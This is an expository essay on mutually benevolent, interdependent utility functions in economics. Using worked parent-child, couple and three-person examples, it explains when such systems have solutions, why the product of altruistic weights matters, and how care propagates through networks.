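# Mutually benevolent utility functions: when they have a solution and what they reduce to

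## Utilities that depend on other people's utilities

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each situation a person could be in, with higher numbers meaning that the person is better off. Utility functions are interdependent when one person's utility depends partly on another's, and mutually benevolent when each person's utility rises with the other's. Families and friends are the usual examples, but the structure does not require affection. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) gives the case of industrialising firms, whose profits add to national income and so to the demand for one another's goods.

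Mutual benevolence makes utilities hard to define. If a mother's utility depends on her son's, and his on hers, nobody can work out either one without already knowing the other. Economists have written about this since at least 1983, when David Pearce described some systems of this kind that have no solution and others that have an absurd one. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) asked more generally when a system of utility functions that refer to one another determines how well off each person is under every allocation of goods. The answer depends on how strongly people care and what they care about.

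### A parent and an adult child

Suppose a mother has a grown son who has moved out. Her private payoff is what she gets from her health, her pension and her garden, before counting any feeling about her son. The son has a private payoff too, from his job, his flat and his friends. Each of them also feels better when the other does. A person's utility is their private payoff plus or minus the effect of caring about others.

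The altruistic weight measures how much one person's utility rises when another's rises by one unit. Suppose the mother's weight on her son is 0.5 and his weight on her is 0.4. If his utility rises by 10, hers rises by 5. A weight of zero means indifference, and a negative weight means envy or spite.

There is some evidence that real parents resemble this one. Schwarze and Winkelmann (2011), in *Happiness and altruism within the extended family*, found a robust association between the happiness of parents and that of their adult children in survey data from the German Socio-Economic Panel for 2000–2004. Their earlier paper, covering 2000–2002, reported that parents' happiness depended positively, but not very strongly, on the happiness of children who had left home. That fits a positive but modest weight on the child. However, self-reported happiness is only a proxy for utility, and the association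 doesn't show whether parents respond to how the child's own life is going or to the child's overall happiness.

A weight of 0.5 also presupposes that the two utilities share a scale. If someone measures the son's utility in units half as large, every change in it becomes twice as many units. The mother's weight on him then falls to 0.25 and his weight on her doubles to 0.8, although neither of them feels any differently. Zizzo, in the encyclopedia entry *Preferences, Interdependent*, lists this need for strong comparability between persons as a limitation of the whole approach, and some economists deny that such comparisons are possible at all. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, make a weaker assumption. They compare utilities only within one person's preferences. The mother has to know how much of her own good she would trade for a given improvement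 in her son's, but no outside judge has to rank the two of them. This is enough to give the weights a meaning, but it doesn't justify adding the mother's utility to the son's and calling the sum social welfare.

### Caring about utilities and caring about payoffs

A mother who wants her son to eat vegetables, whether or not he likes them, cares about what happens to him but ignores his own view of it. Economists call this altruism paternalistic, and what follows does not cover it. A non-paternalistic mother judges her son's good as he does. She might care about his private payoff, meaning how well things are going with his job, flat and friends, or about his utility, which also includes his gladness or worry about other people, including her.

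Simon and colleagues call care for the other's private payoff "specific" altruism and care for the other's utility "general" altruism. They illustrate the difference with two altruists who go out to dinner. Under specific altruism, each counts the other's enjoyment of the meal. Under general altruism, each counts the other's enjoyment of the meal plus anything else that makes the evening good for the other, including the other's pleasure at seeing one's own plate emptied. (The vocabulary varies a good deal between authors. A private payoff may appear as a "traditional" value, a "base utility", a "first-level" utility or a "selfish" preference.)

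Utilities can be defined in a circle only when people care about each other's utilities, rather than each other's private payoffs. Suppose the mother's private payoff is 3 and the son's is 10, with the weights as before. If each cares about the other's private payoff, the mother's utility is 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 and the son's is 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 11.2. Both can be calculated directly because the private payoffs are already known. If each cares about the other's utility instead, the mother's utility is 3 plus half of her son's utility, and his is 10 plus four tenths of hers, so neither can be calculated separately.

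The same contrast appears when a payoff changes. Suppose the son gets a promotion worth one unit of private payoff. If mother and son care about each other's private payoffs, she gains 0.5 and the effects stop there, because her own private payoff hasn't changed. If they care about each other's utilities, the son gains 1, the mother gains 0.5 from that, the son gains another 0.2 because she is happier, she gains 0.1 from his 0.2, and so on. This feedback occurs only when the chain of care leads back to the person whose payoff changed. If the son were indifferent to his mother, the effects would stop with her.

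Researchers disagree about which kind of care better describes people. The decision analysts David Bell and Ralph Keeney argued in 2009 for modeling people as caring only about others' private payoffs, because caring about others' utilities leads to double counting and endless comparisons. In the example, the son's utility already includes his care for his mother, so when she counts his utility she counts part of her own good again. Simon and colleagues answer that the endless comparisons are a mathematical obstacle that one can usually overcome, and that a person's utility reflects how that person is doing more faithfully than the private payoff, which is at best a proxy.

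Commenters on GuySrinivasan's forum post *taking into account another's preferences* had the same dispute. Richard Kennaway found the repeated terms odd and suggested cutting them off after one or two rounds, but admitted he saw no principled way to choose where. Another commenter held that affection works through this repetition, since one can be happy because one's partner is happy because one is happy. A third doubted that people care about each other's utility functions, as opposed to each other's happiness and well-being.

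The charge of double counting seems weak against a description of one person's feelings. If the mother takes pleasure in her son's pleasure on her behalf, a description that leaves it out is incomplete. The charge has more force when somebody adds up everyone's utilities to choose for a group, because a well-loved person's private payoff then enters the total once directly and again through each person who loves them. *Empathetic decision making in social networks* (Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson, 2019) models both kinds of care. In its "global" model, people care about their neighbours' total utility, which already includes the neighbours' care for others. With either kind, maximising the group's welfare means maximising a weighted sum of private payoffs, but the weights differ between the two and depend on who is connected to whom. The choice between the two kinds of care can therefore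 change what a group ought to do. This result doesn't settle whether an observer could tell them apart from one person's choices.

Some people enjoy giving itself, whatever it does for the recipient. This motive can look like care, but it is neither of the two kinds of care. A mother who likes writing the cheque gets that pleasure from her own conduct, so it belongs in her private payoff.

### The general system

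With any number of people, and care that adds up in the simplest way, each person has one equation:

Uᵢ = fᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ Uⱼ  (summing over every person j other than i)

Here Uᵢ is person i's utility, fᵢ is person i's private payoff, and aᵢⱼ is the altruistic weight person i places on person j's utility. The sign Σⱼ adds up the utilities of all the other people, each multiplied by i's weight on that person. Together, the equations form the interdependent system.

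The weights fit into a square table, the weight matrix, with a row for each person who cares and a column for each person they might care about. Suppose the son has a wife, whom the mother has never warmed to:

| | Mother | Son | Wife |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Son | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Wife | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The son's row, for instance, means that his utility is his private payoff plus 0.4 times his mother's utility plus 0.3 times his wife's. The diagonal is all zeros because each person's private payoff already includes their regard for their own situation. If A is the table, U the list of utilities and f the list of private payoffs, the system can be written as U = f + AU.

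For given private payoffs, a solution is a list of utilities that satisfies all the equations at once. For the mother and son alone, with private payoffs of 3 and 10, the utilities 10 and 14 are a solution because 3 + 0.5 × 14 = 10 and 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 14. The figures 8 and 11.2, which were right when each cared about the other's payoff, are not a solution here because 3 + 0.5 × 11.2 = 8.6, not 8.

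Economists mostly want the reduced form of such a system, in which each person's utility is written in terms of private payoffs alone. Goods, money and time affect private payoffs, so the reduced form shows directly how well a given division of them suits each person. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, write it as U = Bf, where B is a second table, calculated from the weight matrix. Each entry of B gives the full effect of one person's private payoff on another person's utility, including the effects that pass through other people's utilities. The entry for a person's own payoff is usually greater than one, because some of the payoff's effect comes back through others. Dividing the other entries for that person's utility by this one gives the reduced-form weights, which measure how much the person's utility responds to each other person's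 private payoff, relative to its response to their own. If the entry for a man's own payoff is two and the entry for his friend's payoff is one, his reduced-form weight on the friend is one half.

The reduced form does not distinguish between caring about someone directly and being affected through someone else. Heifetz and colleagues describe three people, of whom the first and third love each other, while the second cares about the first and may not know that the third exists. In the reduced form, the second person's utility still includes the third person's private payoff. Similarly, the mother in the table puts zero weight on her daughter-in-law, but good news for the daughter-in-law cheers the son, which in turn cheers the mother. The reduced form correctly describes how the mother fares, but it would be misleading as an account of her mind, since it makes her look as if she had traced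 the whole network and chosen to care about her daughter-in-law.

### The regress

I am glad that you are glad that I am glad, and there is no obvious place to stop. Kennaway compared this repetition to reflections in two facing mirrors. GuySrinivasan had in mind an everyday version in which two people each ask what the other wants to do, and each answers that they want whatever the other wants.

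The regress can be understood as the infinite sum f + Af + A²f + …, where f lists everyone's private payoffs and A is the weight matrix. The term Af is what each person feels about those payoffs, A²f is what each feels about the feelings in Af, and so on. If the terms shrink fast enough, the sum converges to a finite total for each person.

The other way is to treat the system as simultaneous equations, with no rounds, and look for a list of utilities that satisfies all of them. Heifetz and colleagues give this a natural interpretation in which each person has only an impression of how well off the others are, and a solution is a state in which all these impressions are correct. Nobody has to follow the chain of gladness through its stages or know who else cares about whom.

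The two readings, as an endless sum and as simultaneous equations, can give different results. Ray and Vohra discuss an example, drawn partly from Pearce, in which two people each put a weight of 2 on the other's utility. If the first person's private payoff falls by 1, then in the endless sum the first person loses 1, the second loses 2 in sympathy, the first loses a further 4, the second a further 8, and so on without reaching a total. The simultaneous equations have exactly one solution, in which the loss makes both people better off. Pearce thought no plausible account of how feelings adjust would produce this result. Solving the equations alone can therefore give an answer that doesn't describe the people's actual feelings. But the sum alone can fail to converge even when the equations have a reasonable answer, particularly when one person loves and the other hates.

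Depending on the weights, and on whether care adds up in the simple way above, a system can turn out as follows:

- It has no solution, as when each person's utility equals the other's plus one, so that each would have to exceed the other.
- It has several solutions. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both can be at 0 or both at 1, and the same circumstances leave a couple happy together or unhappy together.
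- It has a single solution that is perverse, with effects of the wrong sign, as with the two weights of 2.
- It has a single solution with sensible effects of each person's payoff on their own utility, but an unstable one. This happens, for example, if one person puts a weight of 2 on the other and gets a weight of −1 in return: a small misjudgement of the other's utility then sets off swings that grow with every round of reassessment.
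- It has a single solution that is well behaved, as with the mother and son and their weights of 0.5 and 0.4, where good news for either is good news for both and small misjudgements die away.

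## Two people who care about each other

With only two people, one number decides which of these outcomes occurs: the product of their altruistic weights. Call the two people Anna and Ben. Anna has a private payoff of f and puts a weight of a on Ben's utility. Ben has a private payoff of g and puts a weight of b on Anna's. With U₁ for her utility and U₂ for his, the interdependent system is

U₁ = f + aU₂

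U₂ = g + bU₁

### Solving the two equations

Putting Ben's equation into Anna's gives

U₁ = f + a(g + bU₁) = f + ag + abU₁

Ben's utility has disappeared, and Anna's now stands on both sides. Taking abU₁ across leaves (1 − ab)U₁ = f + ag. Unless ab equals 1, dividing by 1 − ab finishes the job, and the same steps work for Ben:

U₁ = (f + ag) / (1 − ab)

U₂ = (g + bf) / (1 − ab)

Heifetz and colleagues reach the same formulas in their two-person example.

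Suppose both weights are 0.5, Anna's private payoff is 10 and Ben's is 4. Then 1 − ab is 0.75, Anna's utility is (10 + 2)/0.75 = 16, and Ben's is (4 + 5)/0.75 = 12. These utilities are consistent with each other, since 10 plus half of 12 is 16, and 4 plus half of 16 is 12.

Anna and Ben can also reach the solution without algebra. Each starts with a utility equal to their private payoff. In every round, each person's new utility is their private payoff plus half of the other's utility from the round before.

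| Round | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 15.63 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 15.75 | 11.81 |
| 6 | 15.91 | 11.88 |

Over any two rounds, each person's distance from the final figure shrinks to a quarter of what it was, because an error passes from Anna to Ben and back and is halved each time. They settle at 16 and 12 wherever they start, even if each begins by believing the other is at −100.

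A commenter on GuySrinivasan's post *taking into account another's preferences* wrote the rounds as a series. Repeated substitution turns Anna's utility into

U₁ = (f + ag)(1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …)

With the numbers above, this is 12 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …), which again comes to 16. The series adds up to 1/(1 − ab) only if ab lies strictly between −1 and 1, while the algebra works for every value of ab except 1. Most of the strange behaviour of pairs comes from values of ab for which the algebra works but the series doesn't converge.

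### What the product decides

The table keeps the private payoffs at 10 and 4 and changes only the weights.

| Product ab | Anna's weight, Ben's weight | Solution (Anna, Ben) | Rounds of updating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1 | 2, 2 | −6, −8 (perverse) | Grow without limit |
| Above 1 | −2, −2 | −0.67, 5.33 (perverse) | Grow without limit |
| Exactly 1 | 1, 1 | None | Grow without limit |
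| Between 0 and 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 16, 12 | Settle |
| Between 0 and 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 10.67, −1.33 | Settle |
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 9.6, −0.8 | Settle, overshooting on the way |
| Exactly −1 | 1, −1 | 7, −3 | Repeat every four rounds |
| Below −1 | 2, −1 | 6, −2 | Swing ever more widely |

The utilities become very sensitive to the weights as the product ab approaches 1. With both weights at 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − ab) is about 50, and Anna's utility is about 700 although her private payoff is still 10. Raising both weights to 1.01, a change in feeling too small for either of them to notice, makes the factor about −50 and her utility about −700.

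When ab = 1, there is normally no solution. In Pearce's example, u = 1 + v and v = 1 + u, both weights and both private payoffs are 1. If both people start at zero, every round of updating adds one to each person's utility, without end. The exception is when f + ag = 0, which makes the two equations equivalent. For example, if Anna's private payoff is 1, Ben's is −1 and both weights are 1, both equations require only that Anna be one unit better off than Ben. She could be at 5 and he at 4, or she at −20 and he at −21. The system then has infinitely many solutions and no way to choose among them.

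### Too much love

Above 1 there is a unique solution again, but its effects have the wrong sign. For two weights of 2, the formula becomes

U₁ = −(f + 2g)/3

and Ben's utility is −(g + 2f)/3. With payoffs of 10 and 4, Anna is at −6 and Ben at −8. The figures do satisfy the equations: 10 + 2 × (−8) is −6, and 4 + 2 × (−6) is −8. If Anna's payoff rises from 10 to 11, her utility falls by a third of a unit and Ben's by two thirds.

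The minus sign arises because each person doubles whatever the other feels. For both utilities to stay constant, the misery that Anna and Ben pass to each other has to exactly offset the good from their private payoffs, so higher private payoffs require more misery. Their feelings would not converge to such a point. If each starts one unit above it, at −5 and −7, they move to −4 and −6 in the next round, then to −2 and −4, and keep rising. If each starts one unit below, they fall just as fast.

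Pearce, whom Ray and Vohra quote, suggested the name "instability" for this pair's "downward spiral" of doubling losses. In this example, the updating diverges and the solution also gets the direction of every effect wrong. A pair with one negative weight can have the first fault without the second.

### Love on one side and resentment on the other

Suppose Anna adores Ben and puts a weight of 2 on his utility, while Ben resents her happiness and puts a weight of −1 on hers. The product ab is −2, so 1 − ab is 3, and the solution is 6 for Anna and −2 for Ben. The signs are as expected. A private gain of 1 for Anna raises her utility by a third and lowers Ben's by a third, and the same gain for Ben raises his by a third and hers by two thirds.

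The rounds of updating never reach this solution. Anna starts at her private payoff of 10 and goes to 18, −2, −18, 22 and then 54, while Ben starts at his of 4 and goes to −6, −14, 6, 22 and then −18. Anna's happiness makes Ben miserable, his misery makes her unhappy, and her unhappiness makes him happy again. Every two rounds, each person's difference from the solution doubles and changes sign.

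How much this matters depends on how people revise their feelings. In the rounds above, both people revise at once and move all the way to the newly calculated figure. If each moves only halfway, Anna passes through 14, 11, 5, 1.25, 2 and 5.56, Ben passes through −1, −5.5, −6.25, −3.63, −0.44 and 0.78, and their values spiral in to 6 and −2. Small enough steps bring any pair with a product below 1 to its solution, however negative the product. When the product is above 1, smaller steps only slow the movement away from the solution, because both people then push in the same direction.

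That difference is a reason to take the solution seriously when ab is below −1 and to distrust it when ab is above 1. Heifetz and colleagues make the same distinction. They require that feelings not be explosive, meaning that when the utilities are disturbed, at least one person's reassessment does not reinforce the disturbance. For two people, their general test reduces to ab < 1. Suppose Anna and Ben, with weights of 2 and −1, both overestimate each other's utility by one unit. Anna's reassessment is then too high by 2, but Ben's is too low by 1, which counteracts the error. If both weights are 2, both reassessments are too high by 2 and reinforce the error.

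If one weight is positive and the other is negative, their product is negative, so the pair always passes this test. The test limits the strength of the feelings only when both people are loving or both are spiteful.

### Mutual spite

The same formulas apply to spite. With both weights at −0.5, Anna's utility is 10.67 and Ben's is −1.33, and updating converges to these values. A private gain of 1 raises Anna's utility by 1.33, because her good fortune annoys Ben and his annoyance pleases her. Mild mutual spite magnifies a person's own payoff just as mild mutual love does, because two negative weights have a positive product. When both weights were 0.5, the same gain also raised Anna's utility by 1.33, but it raised Ben's by 0.67, whereas here it lowers his by 0.67.

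With both weights at −1, Anna's equation requires the two utilities to sum to her private payoff, and Ben's requires them to sum to his. If the payoffs are 10 and 4, no pair of utilities satisfies both equations. If both payoffs are 10, any pair that sums to 10 is a solution, so the equations don't determine either person's utility.

Strong spite gives results as perverse as strong love does. With both weights at −2, Anna's utility is −0.67 and Ben's is 5.33, although her private payoff is more than twice his. A further gain of 1 for Anna lowers her utility by 1/3 and raises Ben's by 2/3, so each would benefit from the other's good luck even though they are enemies. The opposite happens if they update their utilities in rounds. Anna's gain lowers Ben's utility by 2, his loss raises hers by a further 4, and her utility keeps rising while his keeps falling.

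### Why the limit falls on the product

The condition ab < 1 limits the product of the two weights, so one person can care about the other more than about themselves if the other's weight is small enough. GuySrinivasan, who noticed this condition in his own algebra, added that things should converge if no one's weight reaches 1. That is sufficient but stricter than necessary, and the size of a single weight depends on the units anyway.

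Suppose Anna's weight on Ben is 4 and his weight on her is 0.2. If we measure Ben's utility in units 4.5 times smaller, every figure for him becomes 4.5 times larger. Anna's feelings are unchanged, but her weight per unit of his utility falls to 4/4.5, or 0.89, and his weight on her rises to 0.2 × 4.5, or 0.9. Both weights are now below 1, and their product is still 0.8. In general, making Ben's figures k times larger changes Anna's weight from a to a/k and Ben's from b to kb, so their product stays the same. Two positive weights can both be brought below 1 in this way exactly when their product is below 1. A change of units is the simplest of the transformations Bergstrom looked for in his 1999 paper, which alter the utility functions but not anyone's preferences over allocations.

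Overlooking the units can exclude well-behaved pairs. Ray and Vohra require, among other things, that when utilities are very large, a round of updating must make the largest of them smaller. Anna's weight of 4 fails this, because a huge utility for Ben gives her one about four times as large. Heifetz and colleagues point out in a footnote that Ray and Vohra's analysis therefore leaves out pairs with one weight above 1 and a product of weights below 1. But the same pair passes once Ben's utility is measured in the smaller units, so the two papers differ less here than Heifetz and colleagues suggest. They do differ on pairs like the one with weights of 2 and −1, which fail Ray and Vohra's condition in any units.

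Because only the product of the weights matters, the sums can converge even when the weights are extremely unequal. In the discussion under *taking into account another's preferences*, one commenter considered weights of 50 and 0.01, whose product is 0.5. If Anna has the weight of 50, she ranks outcomes by f + 50g and Ben ranks them by g + 0.01f, so both care almost entirely about how things go for Ben. The commenter agreed that the sums converge but doubted that such a relationship could last.

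### What the recursion changes

Anna's utility is (f + ag)/(1 − ab). When ab is below 1, the divisor is a positive constant, so it doesn't affect which of two outcomes she prefers. She therefore ranks outcomes by f + ag, just as she would if she cared about Ben's private payoff but ignored his concern for her. A pair's reduced-form weights are thus the altruistic weights a and b.

GuySrinivasan's example was a couple choosing dinner. Suppose Anna's private payoffs are 10 for burgers, 9 for Italian food and 4 for sandwiches at home, and Ben's are 2, 5 and 6. With both weights at 0.5, Anna's f + ag is 11, 11.5 and 7, and Ben's g + bf is 7, 9.5 and 8. Both choose Italian, which neither would have chosen alone. If each weighs the other's total utility instead of only the other's private payoff, all six figures are divided by 0.75 and both rankings stay the same.

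Ben's weight on Anna, b, doesn't influence what she wants, because it enters her equation only through the term abU₁, the pleasure she takes in his pleasure at her utility. That term rises exactly when her utility rises for other reasons, so it strengthens her existing preferences without changing which option she prefers. GuySrinivasan found this hard to believe and suspected that he had accidentally made a depend on b, but the behavior of abU₁ is a simpler explanation. The result is peculiar to pairs and generally fails once care can pass through a third person.

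The circle does change the size of the utilities. Without it, Anna's utility would have been 12 instead of 16, and Ben's would have been 9 instead of 12. When one weight is negative, the circle shrinks the utilities. For example, weights of 0.5 and −0.5 multiply every utility by 0.8.

Commenters under the post disagreed about whether this change of size means anything. One said it doesn't, because multiplying a utility function by a positive constant leaves every choice the same, including choices between gambles. On this view, caring about utilities and caring about private payoffs are two descriptions of the same preferences. Another replied that the constant matters when comparing situations with different weights, such as the couple together and the couple apart. This commenter argued that happiness is better when shared, and that a model leaves this out if Ben's company makes no difference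 to Anna's enjoyment of her own good news. The first commenter answered that Anna's private payoff can always be redefined to include the effect. The second replied that she would then need new private payoffs every time she changed company, whereas without the redefinition only the weights have to change.

Each of them seems right about a different use of the numbers. The factor makes no difference to predicting what Anna will choose while her feelings and Ben's stay fixed, but it matters to whether she would be better off loving Ben more. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark pointed out in 1988 that more love can leave both people worse off when one of them is unhappy by nature. Suppose Anna's private payoff is 2, Ben's is −10, and his weight on her is 0.5. While she is indifferent to him, her utility is 2 and his is −9. If her weight on him rises to 0.5, her utility falls to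 −4 and his falls to −12, because her unhappiness now lowers his utility.

The factor also affects how an outsider who adds up utilities would divide things between Anna and Ben on one side and a stranger whom nobody cares about on the other. It doesn't affect the division between Anna and Ben, because their utilities have the same divisor. With weights of 0.5, one unit of private payoff for Anna adds 2 to the total if she and Ben care about each other's utilities, and 1.5 if they care about each other's payoffs. One unit for the stranger adds 1.

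In Bergstrom's 1989 puzzle, *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, the size of a utility is an observable fact. Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other, and each has a hedonimeter, an imaginary gauge of pleasure, on the abdomen, visible through flimsy clothing. If happiness had such a gauge, each could read the difference between 12 and 16 on the other's. Nobody has one, so the case for treating the enlargement as real is no stronger than the case for treating happiness as having a scale of its own.

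### From Edgeworth to Becker

The ranking f + ag is much older than the recursive system. Hori, in *利他性と効用相互依存* ("Altruism and utility interdependence"), traces the analysis back at least to a footnote in Francis Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). Edgeworth imagined two people making a bargain, X with utility P and Y with utility Π. He suggested that in a calm moment X might try to maximise P + λΠ instead of P, and Y might try to maximise Π + μP. He called λ a coefficient of effective sympathy. He thought such sympathy already influenced domestic contracts and might one day influence political ones.

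P and Π are each person's own utility before any sympathy, so Edgeworth's bargainers care about each other's private payoffs and their utilities are not circular. He concluded that sympathy cuts off both ends of the contract curve, the set of bargains that nobody can change to the benefit of both sides. The most lopsided bargains drop out because even the person they favor would rather give something back. As the coefficients increase, the curve narrows to the bargain with the greatest total utility, which he called the utilitarian point.

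In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) also began with one-way caring. One spouse cares about the other, who for most of the analysis cares about nobody else. Then b is zero, so the product ab is zero however large a is, and a needs no upper limit. Becker concluded that the caring spouse's gifts can offset a shift in income between the two. Suppose the caring spouse earns 70, the other earns 30, and the caring spouse gives 10. If 5 of income now moves from the giver to the receiver, the giver cuts the gift to 5, and both consume what they did before. Hori credits Becker and Robert Barro, both writing in 1974, with the method that made it possible to study the two-way case. Each person's utility is written as a function of the others' utility levels, and the task is to find utility functions over goods that satisfy all these relations together.

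### When each wants the other to have the better part

Edgeworth's curve shrinks to a point as sympathy grows, which leaves open what happens if sympathy keeps growing. Suppose Anna and Ben care about each other's private payoffs, so that Anna ranks bargains by f + ag and Ben by g + bf. When ab = 1, multiplying Ben's expression by a gives Anna's, so they agree about every bargain. If both weights are 1, they both want the greatest total, as at Edgeworth's utilitarian point. If a = 2 and b = 0.5, they both maximise f + 2g. The recursive system normally has no solution at this same value, ab = 1.

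Beyond it they disagree again, this time because each wants the other to have the better part. Bergstrom (1971), in *Interrelated Consumer Preference and Voluntary Exchange*, called this case puzzling and showed that, assuming it does not occur, the pair can reach a competitive equilibrium with voluntary gifts between them.

In the linear model, Anna and Ben can each want the other to have the better part only if the product of their weights, ab, is above 1. Moving one unit of private payoff from Anna to Ben changes f + ag by a − 1, so she wants to give it to him only if a is above 1. Likewise, Ben wants to give a unit to her only if b is above 1. If giving something to Ben lowers Anna's private payoff by one unit and raises his by r units, she wants to hand it over when ar is above 1, and he wants to hand it back when b is above r. Combining these two conditions cancels r and again requires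 ab to be above 1.

So people who care about each other's utilities, and whose system is well behaved, can't have this generous quarrel. Raising the weights past the limit doesn't produce it either. If both weights are 2, Anna's utility in the exact solution is −(f + 2g)/3, so giving Ben a unit of her payoff lowers her utility by 1/3. She would rather keep the better part, though she would like it best if both of them had less. The quarrel can arise only if people care about each other's private payoffs, or count only the first few rounds of caring about each other's utilities.

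Stopping early is more reasonable than it sounds. One commenter under GuySrinivasan's post tried weights of 0.01 and 1,000, whose product is 10, and added up the rounds one at a time. The totals grew without limit but always favoured the same option for both people, so the commenter concluded that a product above 1 does not by itself cause indecision. This holds for any two positive weights. After any whole number of trips around the circle, Anna's running total is f + ag times a positive number, so her ranking never changes. Only the exact solution reverses it, when ab > 1. GuySrinivasan had hoped that the condition ab < 1 would explain why some couples get stuck asking each other what they want to do. Sums that grow without limit don't explain that, but conflicting rankings, as in Bergstrom's case, might.

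Hori approaches the limit from the opposite end. He takes as given how two people rank outcomes and asks whether benevolent feelings about each other's utility could lie behind the rankings. Suppose Anna's utility is f + αg and Ben's is g + βf. Rewriting Anna's in terms of her own payoff and Ben's utility gives

U₁ = (1 − αβ)f + αU₂

If αβ is above 1, her own payoff has a negative effect on her utility when Ben's utility is held fixed. With α and β both equal to 2, for example, her utility is −3f + 2U₂, so for any given level of Ben's utility she would prefer to be worse off herself. Hori calls such cases pathological and excludes them from his definition of altruism. One of the forum commenters claimed that an advantage of caring about private payoffs is that the weights can be as large as one likes. They can, but when αβ is above 1, the two people can't be described as wanting both their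 own good and each other's.

Hori also lets the two make gifts. Suppose they have 12 units of a single good, each person's private payoff is the logarithm of what they consume, and each may give away anything they hold, including what they have just received. If both put a weight of 0.5 on the other's private payoff, each would like to keep 8. Someone who starts with 10 gives away 2, and if neither has more than 8, neither gives anything. If both weights are 2, each would like to keep only 4. Because there are 12 units in all, at least one of them always has more than 4 and wants to give away the excess. Hori shows that the game has an equilibrium from every starting division when the product of the weights is below 1 and from none when it is above 1.

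## Care that passes through a group

In a pair, care can only go back and forth between the same two people. In a larger group it can also reach someone indirectly, and this changes what people want as well as how strongly they feel. Suppose Anna puts a weight of 0.5 on Ben's utility, Ben puts a weight of 0.5 on the utility of his sister Clara, and nobody else cares about anybody. Starting from Clara and working back,

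U₃ = f₃

U₂ = f₂ + 0.5f₃

U₁ = f₁ + 0.5U₂ = f₁ + 0.5f₂ + 0.25f₃

Anna's altruistic weight on Clara is zero, but her utility puts a weight of 0.25 on Clara's private payoff. If Anna could give up 2 units of her own payoff to bring Clara 10, her utility would rise by 0.5 and she would do it. If Anna and Ben cared only about private payoffs, Clara's gain would not raise Anna's utility, and Anna would refuse. For two people, caring about each other's utility is equivalent to caring about each other's private payoff, except for the size of the utilities. Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet (2016), in *Altruism in Networks*, point out that this equivalence does not hold in a network.

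### Adding up the chains

The system U = f + AU rearranges to (I − A)U = f, where I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If I − A has an inverse, the solution is

U = (I − A)⁻¹f

This step replaces the division by 1 − ab for a pair. When the powers of A shrink to zero, this agrees with the endless sum f + Af + A²f + … from the first section, because

(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

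This holds because multiplying the sum of the terms up to Aᵏ by I − A leaves I − Aᵏ⁺¹, and Aᵏ⁺¹ goes to zero as k grows.

Each power of A collects chains of care of one length. The entries of A are direct care. An entry of A² adds up the products aᵢₖaₖⱼ over every possible intermediary k, so it measures care that passes through one other person. A³ does the same for two intermediaries. In the family from the first section, the mother puts 0.5 on her son, the son puts 0.4 on her and 0.3 on his wife, and the wife puts 0.2 on the son. For them, A² is

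| | Mother | Son | Wife |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother | 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Son | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Wife | 0.08 | 0 | 0.06 |

The mother's 0.15 on the wife is 0.5 × 0.3. Her 0.2 on herself is her pleasure in her son's pleasure at her own good fortune. The next power, A³, happens to be 0.26 times A, and A⁴ is 0.26 times A², so the whole series is easy to add up:

| Effect on | of mother's payoff | of son's payoff | of wife's payoff |
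| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother | 1.27 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Son | 0.54 | 1.35 | 0.41 |
| Wife | 0.11 | 0.27 | 1.08 |

Dividing each row by the person's own entry gives the reduced-form weights. The mother puts a weight of 0.16 on her daughter-in-law's private payoff, and the daughter-in-law puts 0.10 on the mother's, although neither cares about the other directly. The mother's weight on her son's payoff is 0.53, slightly above her altruistic weight of 0.5, because his good fortune pleases his wife, her pleasure makes him happier, and his mother shares in that added happiness.

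In all these figures, the reduced-form weight that one person puts on another is the total of all chains from the first to the second that don't return to the first. Any chain from the mother to her son can be cut at its last visit to the mother. The pieces before the cut add up to her own entry in the table, 1.27, so dividing the total for all chains from mother to son by 1.27 leaves the total for the pieces after the cut. These pieces are the direct link of 0.5, alone or followed by round trips from the son to his wife, each of which multiplies the weight by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Their total is 0.5/(1 − 0.06), or 0.53.

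Under this rule, only part of the two-person result holds in a group. Reduced-form weights no longer equal altruistic weights, because care can pass around loops among other people. But nobody's weight on the mother appears in her reduced-form weights, since a chain that used it would have to return to her. If her son came to love her twice as much, her utility would change but her ranking of outcomes would not, though that ranking does depend on his feelings about his wife.

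### Groups without loops

In the example of Anna, Ben and Clara, no chain of care leads back to its starting point. Such a network always has exactly one solution, however strong the weights, because the people can be numbered so that everyone cares only about people with higher numbers. The numbers increase along every chain, so among n people no chain has more than n − 1 links, and the series is finite. If Anna's weight on Ben and Ben's weight on Clara were both 100, Anna's utility would be f₁ + 100f₂ + 10,000f₃, which is lopsided but well defined. The result also holds for negative weights. Becker's couple is the smallest network of this kind.

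So only loops can prevent the utility functions from having a solution. If a network consists of clusters with loops inside them but only one-way care between them, an analyst can test each cluster separately and ignore the weights between clusters.

### How fast care dies away

Now suppose that Anna, Ben and Clara all care about one another, with these weights:

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
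| Anna | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Clara | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

Suppose everyone starts by overestimating the others' utilities, Anna's by 2 units and Ben's and Clara's by 1 unit each. After one round of updating, the error in Anna's utility is 1 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6, the error in Ben's is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and the error in Clara's is 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Each error is now 0.8 times its original size and will shrink by the same factor in every later round.

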